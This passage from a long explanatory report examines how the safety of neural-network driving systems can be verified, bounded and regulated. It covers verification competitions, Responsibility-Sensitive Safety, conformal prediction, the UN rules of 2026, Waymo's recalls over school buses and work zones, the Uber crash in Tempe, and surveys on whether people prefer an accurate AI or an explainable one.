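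These proofs cover single pieces of advice, but avoiding a collision depends on a series of them and on how the aircraft moves. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) started with two aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards, second by second, to see whether the networks' advice could have led there. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, that the aircraft followed the advice instantly and that the intruder flew straight at constant speed.

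Within a minute, they found near-collisions. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the network turned it back. Random testing could easily have missed some of these dangers. When the aircraft were also getting closer in altitude, 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters produced only about seven near-collisions in total.

Bak and Tran could prove safety only after they limited the aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and rounded the networks' inputs to a grid. The proof took 32 minutes. It needed no access to the weights, because the method only runs the network on each rounded input. But the method is practical only for networks with a handful of inputs, and a camera image has thousands or millions.

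### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest round, which again compared how fast the tools are and how well they cope with large networks. For the previous round, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give detailed results. These are for the overall winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN:

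| Network | Weights | What the tool had to check | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice in specified situations | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Changes to every pixel | 45 | 0 | 43 |
| Two small vision transformers | About 70,000 | Changes of 1/255 of full brightness to every pixel | 200 | 125 | 0 |

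The tool had less than two minutes for each ACAS Xu case, so verifiers have improved greatly since 2017. The table also shows that the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool settled every case for VGG-16 but left more than a third unsettled for transformers with a tiny fraction as many weights. The organisers of the transformer test had left out most of the easy cases, so the tool would have settled a larger share of a random sample.

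The traffic-sign result is the most relevant to driving. The most accurate of these classifiers recognises 96% of German signs, yet the tool proved none of the 45 cases and found a picture that changed the answer in 43 of them. The test used only three photos for each network, and some of the allowed changes were fairly large. In a test of object detection, the tool proved 61 of 72 cases, but the detector was a much smaller version of a common design and its pictures were only 52 pixels wide.

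A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. One test in the competition had 50 cases with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so no correct proof was possible. Two verifiers still reported proofs, one for 12 cases and the other for 18. The winner, whose team had designed the test, found all 50 counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues also discovered that some counterexamples worked on one kind of computer but not on another, because the machines round numbers differently. A carmaker would therefore have to verify the calculation that the car's own chip performs.

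### Nobody can write a formula for "pedestrian"

A successful verification guarantees that the property holds for every input in the set. Someone still has to choose a property that matters and describe the set, a task researchers call the specification problem. This is manageable for ACAS Xu because each of its inputs is a quantity with a meaning. "The other aircraft is close and approaching from the left" can be written as a few inequalities.

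A specification can seem sensible and still be too strict. Katz and colleagues tested 36 networks for the property that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The property failed in 35 of them. The developers then decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice.

Proving that a driving network reports a pedestrian in every image that contains one would require a formula over pixel values that picks out exactly those images. Nobody can write such a formula. It would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the car could use it instead of the network.

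Researchers therefore take a photo that a person has labelled and verify the network on pictures very close to it. These pictures leave out most of what happens on a road. If a pedestrian in a black coat moves one pixel to the left in front of a white wall, pixels at the edge of the coat change from white to black, which is far more than 1/255. One set of cases in the 2025 competition covers camera movements, but some of those movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

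A network can also pass such a test while relying on the wrong feature. If it recognises cows by the grass, changing each pixel by 1/255 leaves the grass green, so the verifier may correctly prove that the answer stays "cow". Moayeri and colleagues found that training against small attacks can make a network rely more on backgrounds. People can verify a network without understanding its features, but a proof of robustness is no evidence that those features are the right ones.

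One way around the problem is to let another network define the images. In a set of cases from Stony Brook University, a generator draws a camera image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, using four other numbers to vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance based on the image, and the verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the chosen value. The winner settled all 21 cases, proving 9 and finding counterexamples for 12. This property is much closer to what a driver needs, but a proof covers only the images that the generator can draw, and real roads may look different.

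### Enforcing limits around the network

Engineers can also leave the network unchanged and limit what the car does with its output. A separate program checks each planned action while the car is driving and blocks or replaces any that break a rule. Waymo's validation layer and the backup brake on Motional's test car are runtime limits of this kind.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, based on the legal duty to take reasonable care. The rules are meant to guarantee that a car never causes a crash. It could still be in one, because a car boxed in by traffic can do nothing if another car swerves into it.

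The best-known rule sets the smallest safe gap behind another car. It assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating during its response time and then brakes more gently. The gap is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u is the speed of the car in front. The car behind accelerates at no more than a during its response time ρ, then brakes at b or harder, while the car in front brakes at no more than B. Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour), ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s².

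- During its response time, the car behind travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5², or 10.25 metres, and speeds up to 21 metres per second.
- It then needs 21²/(2 × 4), or about 55.1 metres, to stop.
- The car in front stops in 20²/(2 × 8), or 25 metres.
- The gap must therefore be 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof that cars obeying this kind of rule don't collide when one follows another. The proof also holds for code generated from the same model. It applies to any planner, even one that nobody understands, because the rule restricts only how the car moves.

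The numbers have to be right, though. If the road is wet and the car behind can brake at only 3 m/s², it will hit the stopped car at 10.5 metres per second even though it kept the required gap. A cautious choice of b would prevent this but would make the car leave gaps that other drivers cut into. If the designers assumed that both cars could brake at 8 m/s², the required gap would shrink from 40 metres to 13. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted companies and regulators to agree on such values.

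The rule also depends on the perception network detecting the car in front. If the network misses it, the program has no gap to check and doesn't override the planner. Suppose the missed car is 40.4 metres ahead and brakes as before. It stops 65.4 metres ahead of where the following car was when the braking began. The following car, still travelling at 20 metres per second, hits it about 3.3 seconds after the braking began. The proof remains correct, but its assumption that the car would be detected was false. A network that had learned to find cars by their tail lights could miss a car with broken lights and cause this crash.

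Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing separately. They want at least two independent systems to look for each object. They argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to show that sensing errors cause fewer than one death in a billion hours. If each system dangerously misses a car once in 32,000 hours, and the two fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours.

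But if even 1% of one system's failures also affect the other, perhaps because fog hides the car from both, they will fail together about once in 3 million hours, roughly 300 times as often. Two networks trained on similar recordings may also have learned the same shortcut. Engineers can look for this by comparing the systems' mistakes or finding which features each relies on.

### Conformal prediction

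Conformal prediction uses a network's past errors to put a margin of error around its next prediction. Suppose a network forecasts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. Engineers run it on recordings of 99 pedestrians who were not in its training data and measure the distance between each forecast and the pedestrian's true position. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 metres, they draw a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres around each new forecast. A new pedestrian has at least a 90% chance of being inside the circle.

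*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes the general method, which is to choose an acceptable failure rate α and take the k-th smallest of n recorded errors, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The guaranteed probability, at least 1 − α, is called coverage. The proof requires the new case and the recorded ones to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new pedestrian's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the errors, and ranks 1 to 90 put the pedestrian inside the circle.

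This argument holds regardless of how the network works or how good it is. A bad network gets bigger circles, so the car has to keep further away from people. Guaranteeing a low failure rate requires a lot of data. For a rate of one in a million, engineers need at least 999,999 recordings. With fewer, k is larger than n, and no recorded error is large enough to set the circle.

Coverage is also an average, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that the promised rate may not hold for each subgroup. Suppose 90% of the recorded pedestrians are adults, who stay inside their circles 95% of the time, and the rest are children, who run about and stay inside only 45% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45%, or 90%. Outside a school where half the pedestrians are children, it drops to 70%, although the network and the circles are the same.

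This is a distribution shift, and it breaks the promise because the new pedestrians are no longer exchangeable with the recorded ones. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls such violations "all too common". A car can cause the shift itself. If engineers adjust its planner to use the new circles, it may pass closer to people, who then move differently from those in the recordings. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this problem for groups of interacting machines by allowing for the change in behaviour when setting the margins.

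Other repairs replace exchangeability with a weaker assumption. If engineers know what the new conditions are, they can give more weight to recordings that resemble them. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for cases where the mix of groups changes and the groups are unknown. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) recovers some of the lost coverage by enlarging the prediction sets, assuming the shift stays within a known limit.

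Wang and colleagues tested their methods on images and text, and Siahkali and colleagues used small pictures of digits and everyday objects. Driving in traffic is very different, because the guarantee would have to hold for people and places that the recordings don't include. Engineers who know which groups matter can calibrate each one separately, so that children get larger circles than adults. If they found that the network estimates walking speed from a person's height, they would have a reason to calibrate separately for children before a car drove past a school.

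## What must a maker show a regulator, and what happens when a repair fails?

Every guarantee depends on assumptions, and before a car carries passengers someone, in many countries a regulator, has to judge whether its maker's assumptions are reasonable. Crash records, simulations, proofs and limits on where the car may go each cover only part of the question, so makers combine them in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

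### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system, such as "this car can carry passengers in Phoenix, by day and night, without unreasonable risk". The maker divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. One of them might be that the car stays out of closed lanes, and the argument for it could go like this:

- In 1,000 test drives past closed lanes, the car never entered one.
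- By the rule of three, its failure rate on closures like these is probably below 0.3%.
- The closures it will meet in use are like the ones in the tests.
- If it enters a closed lane anyway, it slows down and alerts remote staff.

A regulator can check the statistics quickly, but it is much harder to show that lane closures in use will resemble the ones in the tests. Suppose every test closure had a row of cones and a flashing arrow board. The network may have learned to recognise only the arrow board, in which case the car would drive into a lane closed by cones alone. If an engineer covered the board and the car still kept out of the lane, that would be better evidence than another thousand drives past the same kind of closure. Finding out which features a network relies on can therefore strengthen the weakest part of a safety case, though a maker can write one without doing so.

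Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, which killed 167 people. The operator knows the platform best, so it must argue that the platform is safe, and the regulator looks for flaws in the argument. But people who set out to argue that something is safe may look mostly for evidence that it is. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for about thirty years. That assumption made them less thorough, and they missed the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft, fuel reaching a hot pipe.

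### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for cars that do all of the driving themselves. There are two versions because countries regulate cars in two ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it can be sold. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles, and it has no effect until a country writes it into national law. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a summary of the second version with notes from the drafting meetings, records that China was already preparing a more detailed national regulation.

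Both versions take a maker through the same steps. First, the maker needs a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding hazards, deciding when software is ready and responding to incidents. Auditors check these procedures. The audit covers the whole life of the driving system, because a company that tests carefully before launch may still ignore reports afterwards.

The maker then tests the car in simulation, on a track and on public roads, and must show that its simulator is realistic enough for the results to count. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the car must drive at least as well as a competent human. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises the guidance that the forum's experts have been drafting on how much testing is enough. Under one proposal from the European Commission, makers would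 judge coverage by the driving environment, the skills the car needs, the types of scenario and the traffic rules, since none is sufficient alone. Under another, they would test with people who resemble the car's real users, not only with engineers.

Next, the maker sets out its claims and evidence in a safety case. Assessors can use those claims to choose their own tests, including some at or beyond the edge of the car's operational design domain. This makes it harder for a maker to do well by preparing for a known list of tests.

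Once the car is in use, the maker must monitor it and report certain incidents, and the car must store data for officials to examine. The draft guidance sets thresholds for reportable events. The engineering association SAE has proposed that a weakness in the system should count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of how often it occurs and how much harm it does supports that conclusion.

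None of the requirements in these summaries would make a maker explain how a network reaches its decisions. The closest is another SAE proposal, under which a maker would have to find the root cause of any collision during pre-approval tests. If the driving system helped to cause the collision, the maker would also have to show how it had dealt with the cause. But engineers can give a root cause at several levels of detail. For example, they might report that the planner treated the cones as less important than debris in the next lane. That may be enough for a repair, but it doesn't identify what in the image led the network to that ranking.

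Because the rules leave out the network's reasoning, they can apply equally to a car with separate stages, an end-to-end driving model or a design nobody has thought of yet. But assessors then depend on having chosen the right tests. The experts' list of future work also includes software updates, remote assistance and the requirements for the safety case itself. Updates matter most here, since a maker that retrains its network every few weeks needs to know how much of its old safety case it can keep.

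### What national regulators ask for

American federal law has no approval step for automated driving. Makers certify that their cars meet standards for features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but none of these standards tests how a computer drives. NHTSA, the federal car-safety regulator, acts afterwards by investigating defects and, if necessary, ordering recalls. It can do so without explaining what caused the failure. In a 1975 case about truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court ruled that a record of significant failures in normal use can prove a defect even if nobody has identified the engineering fault.

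California requires a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or operate driverless cars, and rules the DMV adopted in April 2026 let it restrict part of a company's operations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 holds self-driving vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and it can be a crime to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent future ones, without assigning blame. The Act doesn't require a vehicle's neural network to be interpretable.

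The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. But the Act leaves cars to the EU's separate vehicle-safety laws, and only obliges the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules about AI. The wording would also need adapting for robotaxis, because their output is the car's movement, which nobody aboard has to interpret before it happens.

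Aviation guidance goes further. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance includes a part on explainability, defined as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results. The agency separates what pilots need during a flight from what engineers and investigators need before and after it. A pilot with seconds to accept or reject advice needs a short explanation, while an investigator needs recorded data and time. The agency also expects that people will sometimes be unable to understand enough of how a network works, and asks for extra protection in those cases, such as a monitor or a backup.

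That guidance covers systems that assist a person or work alongside one, but not machines that act alone, such as driverless cars. A robotaxi would have no one to use the pilot's kind of explanation, but the investigator's kind would be just as useful.

### The school-bus repair

Two faults in Waymo's cars show how these arrangements work. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses.

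Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which a maker notifies the regulator of a defect. The cars had long been programmed to move out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the system sometimes classified a car waiting behind a bus as blocking it, and the car drove past the bus to get out of its way.

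Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed a school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report about another case. By the end of October, Waymo's engineers had noticed that their cars were passing school buses more often, identified the behaviour and written a repair. They installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. In December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, which for a robotaxi fleet means a formal notice and a software update, not a garage visit. It reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo also declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, because it considered the repair sufficient.

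The cars kept passing school buses after the repair. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, is examining cases in Austin, including two from January 2026. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the repair had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said every car had the new software. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

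The 12 citations before the repair came within about seven weeks, or roughly 1.6 a week. At that rate, Waymo would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between March and the query, but it reports none. Unless school districts stopped looking, its cars were probably passing buses much less often by then. But a citation requires a witness or a camera, so the lack of citations doesn't mean the violations have stopped.

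This case suggests that finding a cause may not be enough to prevent further incidents. Waymo had good evidence for a specific explanation, because the behaviour appeared with one software release and the older feature had not caused the problem before. It also reports that it validated the repair before installing it. But its engineers had been investigating an increase in incidents. If the cars were already passing some buses for another reason, undoing the effect of the August release would only return the rate to its earlier level. The later incidents might also come from the same fault in situations that the repair didn't cover, or from newer software. NHTSA has not yet published a finding on their cause.

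### Freeway work zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. Within six months its cars were driving into lanes that road crews had closed. The dates matter for judging the repairs:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo or the regulator did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix passed ramp-closure signs into planned work zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its procedures |
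| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, then recalled 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | No incidents in the recall report | Waymo installed new software and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Waymo narrowed where the cars could drive on 6 November |
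| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents | Waymo added restrictions on 10 and 11 November |
| 11 November | | California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere |
| 19 November | | Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles without a final remedy |

The entries up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo amended on 2 July. For the Phoenix cases, Waymo wrote that its cars had not recognised the ramp-closure signs. For the Bay Area cases, it wrote that the cars had put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the work zone, or both. The form has a separate space for the cause of the defect, which Waymo left empty.

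The remedy addressed both possibilities. Waymo improved its cars' recognition of work zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. It also changed how it kept cars away from planned closures, and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. When the cause is uncertain, it might be sensible to repair everything that could be responsible, and slowing down limits the harm if the repair fails.

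AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* and Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report, give the same count of the later incidents from Waymo's new filing, eight and then three. Tiền Phong adds that the cars had failed to correctly identify lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or work vehicles. The new recall covers Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, while the June recall covered only the fifth.

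### Sorting out the dates

The DMV and Waymo appear to disagree about when three cars entered a work zone together. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, quotes a DMV spokesman who dated this to 5 November. Waymo's filing lists three incidents on 9 November. Both accounts could be right if these were separate events and the three cars of 5 November were among the eight in the first group. Otherwise, one of the dates is wrong and both accounts describe the same three cars. Waymo's total is 11 either way.

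The day after the DMV's date for the work-zone entry, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic so officers could clear debris. This incident was probably also one of the eight, because Waymo's description includes lanes closed by patrol cars.

News reports also differ about when Waymo returned to freeways after the June recall. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts the return in July, and Freedom Bunker reports that the cars were back on freeways in Phoenix on 29 July. The best evidence is Waymo's own filing with NHTSA, which gives 25 June as the date it began to return. The later dates may be when passengers in particular cities could book freeway rides again.

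California's ban took effect on 11 November but became public on the 17th, which is why some reports seem to use the later date. Waymo filed its recall on the 19th and announced it on the 20th.

### The case that monitoring worked

Someone who bases trust on outcomes can point out that, according to Waymo, none of the closed-lane events led to a collision or injury (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Waymo restricted its cars one day after the seven entries in May. In November it restricted them again, before any of the 11 incidents had ended in a crash, and then took every driverless car off the freeways, although California's order applied only in that state. It kept running its service on city streets, where it has the good crash record described earlier. When a human driver goes through a row of cones, usually nobody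 finds out, and nobody can correct thousands of other drivers the next day.

The restrictions also didn't require an explanation of the fault. A company that knows its cars enter closed freeway lanes can remove freeways from their operational design domain without knowing why the cars do it.

The lack of collisions is weak evidence of safety, however. If each entry into a closed lane had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, the chance of 11 entries without one would still be about 5%, since (1 − 0.24)¹¹ ≈ 0.05. The record is therefore compatible with a collision in nearly one entry out of four. Cars that enter the same work zone together also face much the same danger, so 11 entries provide less evidence than 11 independent trials. The people most at risk were road workers, who had no car to protect them.

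Dividing by all of Waymo's trips would also be misleading, because most of them never passed a closed freeway lane. The company carries passengers on more than half a million trips a week, so 11 incidents in about six weeks is around one for every 260,000 trips. The useful figure is the number of times the cars entered a closed lane divided by the number of closed lanes they encountered, which Waymo hasn't published. If the cars encountered 1,000 closed lanes, for example, they entered about 1% of them.

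Monitoring was also slower in the autumn than in May. The eight incidents happened over up to five weeks before Waymo narrowed its operations, and three more followed. Outsiders also noticed some of the problems. Passengers in another vehicle filmed the car on Interstate 280, and Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that officers had to block it with their patrol cars. A news report had prompted the federal school-bus investigation.

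Collision counts leave out what passengers experience. Elliot Slade and his fiancée were in a Waymo that drove through a work zone in May with police behind it. He told CBS that the car "sped up" and that he thought they were going to die. According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, the company gave him three free rides.

### What a better diagnosis could have changed

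The other reading starts from the fact that Waymo restricted its cars, repaired them, sent them back and had to stop them again for much the same behaviour. The DMV made this point in its reasons for the ban, saying that three cars had entered a work zone "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions" (quoted in ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026).

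Waymo's two possible causes need different repairs. If the car doesn't recognise a work zone, it needs better perception, perhaps from more training pictures of closed lanes. If it recognises the zone but moves into it to avoid something else, more pictures won't help, and engineers have to change how the planner weighs one danger against another. Engineers can tell the two causes apart by replaying the recording of each drive. If the system's description of the scene includes the closed lane, the car recognised it. They can then delete the other hazard from the recording and see whether the car stays in its lane.

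Even a finding that the network "failed to recognise the work zone" doesn't show which features it uses to recognise one. If every recording from the May closures had orange warning signs, for instance, a network retrained on those recordings might still drive into a lane closed only by a patrol car.

It would also help to know how many closed lanes the cars had passed safely after the repair. If they passed 300 without entering one, the failure rate could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three. At that rate, cars passing 1,000 closures a week would enter about ten of them. Several weeks without an entry after a return to freeways may only show that the cars haven't met many closures yet. Waymo's exposure was also growing, since it added freeway service in Austin in September.

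All of this is only a possibility, because the public filings do not show whether a neural network was at fault in any of these incidents. The failure could have been in a network that detects cones, a learned planner, a rule that a programmer wrote, a map that lacked the closure, or the staff procedures for keeping cars away from roadworks. The "and/or" also doesn't prove that Waymo didn't know the cause. The seven cars may have failed in different ways, or Waymo's engineers may have a complete explanation that the company has legal and commercial reasons not to put on a public form.

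Better knowledge of the cause might have prevented the autumn incidents, but nobody outside the company can tell. Outsiders can't even determine whether the company misdiagnosed the problem or diagnosed it correctly but repaired it poorly.

A second recall that Waymo filed on the same day shows how much more useful a specific cause is. On 8 May a Waymo stopped at a hand signal from a police officer directing traffic. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. According to Waymo, as reported by Tiền Phong, the system recognised the signal but no longer followed it once the officer was out of sight. A reader can work out from this what the repair must do and how to test it, by hiding the officer for different lengths of time. Waymo finished installing the repair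 on 6 November. The explanation doesn't refer to weights or features, or establish whether the lapse was in a network or in ordinary code.

CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that, to return, the company must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. California has not made an explanation a condition. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, though the order rules out driverless tests in the state. After two repairs that didn't prevent further incidents, the DMV could reasonably ask not just for a list of passed tests but also which recordings the engineers replayed, what they changed in them, and whether the repaired car also stays out of kinds of closure they didn't use to develop the repair.

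### Tempe, where investigators could follow the software

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The safety operator at the wheel had been looking at her phone. In its November 2019 report, the NTSB reconstructed what the software had done almost moment by moment.

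The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was more than enough time to stop. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and alternated between the two before classifying her as a bicycle. It wasn't designed to account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

The software used an object's earlier positions to predict where it would go, but it was designed to discard them whenever the object's label changed. Because Herzberg's label kept changing, the software predicted at some moments that she would stay still and at others that she would move along the next lane. It never detected that she was walking steadily into the car's path.

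With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, so that false alarms wouldn't cause violent braking and the operator would have time to take over. After the wait, the car began to slow, but only gently, because the software was designed not to brake hard if that could no longer prevent the crash. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. Braking at 7 m/s² as soon as the software detected the danger would have reduced that to about 17 miles per hour, ignoring the brakes' short response time. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to keep the two systems from interfering with each other.

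Investigators could explain all this because the software worked in stages and recorded what each stage produced, which gave them a list of labels, predicted paths and times. They didn't need to interpret a network's weights, and they didn't find out which features had made the classification change. They still learned enough to identify repairs, which were to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake at once. Uber later ran the recorded data through revised software and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

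The report is also a reason not to expect too much from readable software. Uber's engineers had written the rule that discarded an object's history and the rule that delayed braking, and could have read both at any time, but the car was still on a public road. The board gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, and criticised Uber for assessing risks and supervising its operators poorly. An explanation of the software would have saved Herzberg only if someone had looked for the fault before the crash.

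The Tempe report and Waymo's filings also serve different purposes. Independent investigators with access to Uber's data spent 20 months on one death, whereas a recall report is a short form that the maker itself fills in within days of deciding there is a defect. The NTSB's open investigation of the Austin school buses is closer to the Tempe report, and could give the public the account of that fault missing from the recall report.

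Waymo's modules also produce a readable list of objects, so its recordings may show whether the closed lane was on the list for each of the 11 cars. If it was, the fault came later, in how the planner used that information. The planner's part would be harder to follow than Uber's written rules because learned embeddings also pass between Waymo's modules. An end-to-end driving model might record no such list, and investigators would then have to rely on replaying the drive with changes to the scene.

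## Does the public want explanations or results?

California can decide whether Waymo's cars may use its freeways, but people decide whether to ride in them. Public acceptance is poor evidence of safety, but it matters because an unpopular technology can lose its passengers and its permits however good its safety record is. People who base trust on outcomes often expect the public to do the same, and to accept a good enough record or a guarantee without an explanation of the network. This expectation has some support in surveys about AI in general, but much less in surveys about self-driving cars.

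### Accuracy and explanation on one slider

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain for *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They told participants that an AI is explainable if someone can describe in non-technical terms how it reaches its decisions. This definition doesn't distinguish faithful explanations from merely plausible ones, and participants probably assumed that any explanation would be true.

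In the first studies, people rated how important it was that an AI be explainable "even if it performs accurately". On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant moderately important, representative samples gave average ratings of 3.70 in the United States and 3.68 in Britain. The typical rating was 5 for an AI that reviews parole cases and 2 for one that organises photos. Ratings did not differ significantly between AIs that made the decision and AIs that only advised a person. In a later study, the average rating was still at least 3.72 when the AI was right 90% of the time.

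In those studies, participants could get an explanation without giving up any accuracy. In the last two, they had to give up some. They moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. The five cases were allocating vaccines, sending help after a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring, and giving standby passengers seats on a flight.

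In both studies, the average answer was slightly on the accuracy side of the midpoint. Dividing the published test statistic t by √n gives the average's distance from the midpoint in standard deviations, which is 12.21/√2,240, or 0.26, in one study and 19.00/√6,720, or 0.23, in the other. If the answers formed a bell curve, about 60% of them would be on the accuracy side.

People wanted explanations more when the stakes were high, but they were also more willing to give up explanations for accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues call this second effect extremely small in their largest study, where each person saw only one level of stakes.

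The slider may also have favoured accuracy, because an AI that is never right is useless however well it explains itself. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may also have made it more attractive. The positions between the two ends had no error rates attached, so the results can't show how many extra mistakes people would accept to get an explanation.

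### Two British juries

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry, that each had five days to consider the question. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the English population. They questioned expert witnesses and then voted on three systems. The first was less accurate than human experts but explained its decisions fully, the second matched the experts and gave partial explanations, and the third was more accurate than the experts but explained nothing.

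| Decision | Full explanation, below expert accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, above expert accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Matching a donor kidney to a patient | 3% | 6% | 92% |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| Dealing with an offender | 42% | 36% | 22% |

The jurors' reasons are more useful than the percentages because they can apply to cases the juries didn't discuss. A stroke patient needs the right diagnosis quickly, and the jurors had heard that patients seldom ask how doctors reached it. One juror compared a kidney patient to a lottery winner, who doesn't care what order the balls came up in. But a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time. Jurors also doubted that there is one best person for a job, or that a computer can judge whether someone will reoffend, so higher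 accuracy meant less to them in those cases. They wanted explanations there partly so people could find and challenge bias.

With 36 jurors, each vote accounts for nearly three percentage points. The two juries also disagreed about recruitment: Manchester's jurors split evenly, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the middle option. The witnesses may have affected the results too. They included a patient waiting for a kidney in the medical cases, but nobody spoke as a job applicant or an offender.

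### A Danish experiment with the opposite result

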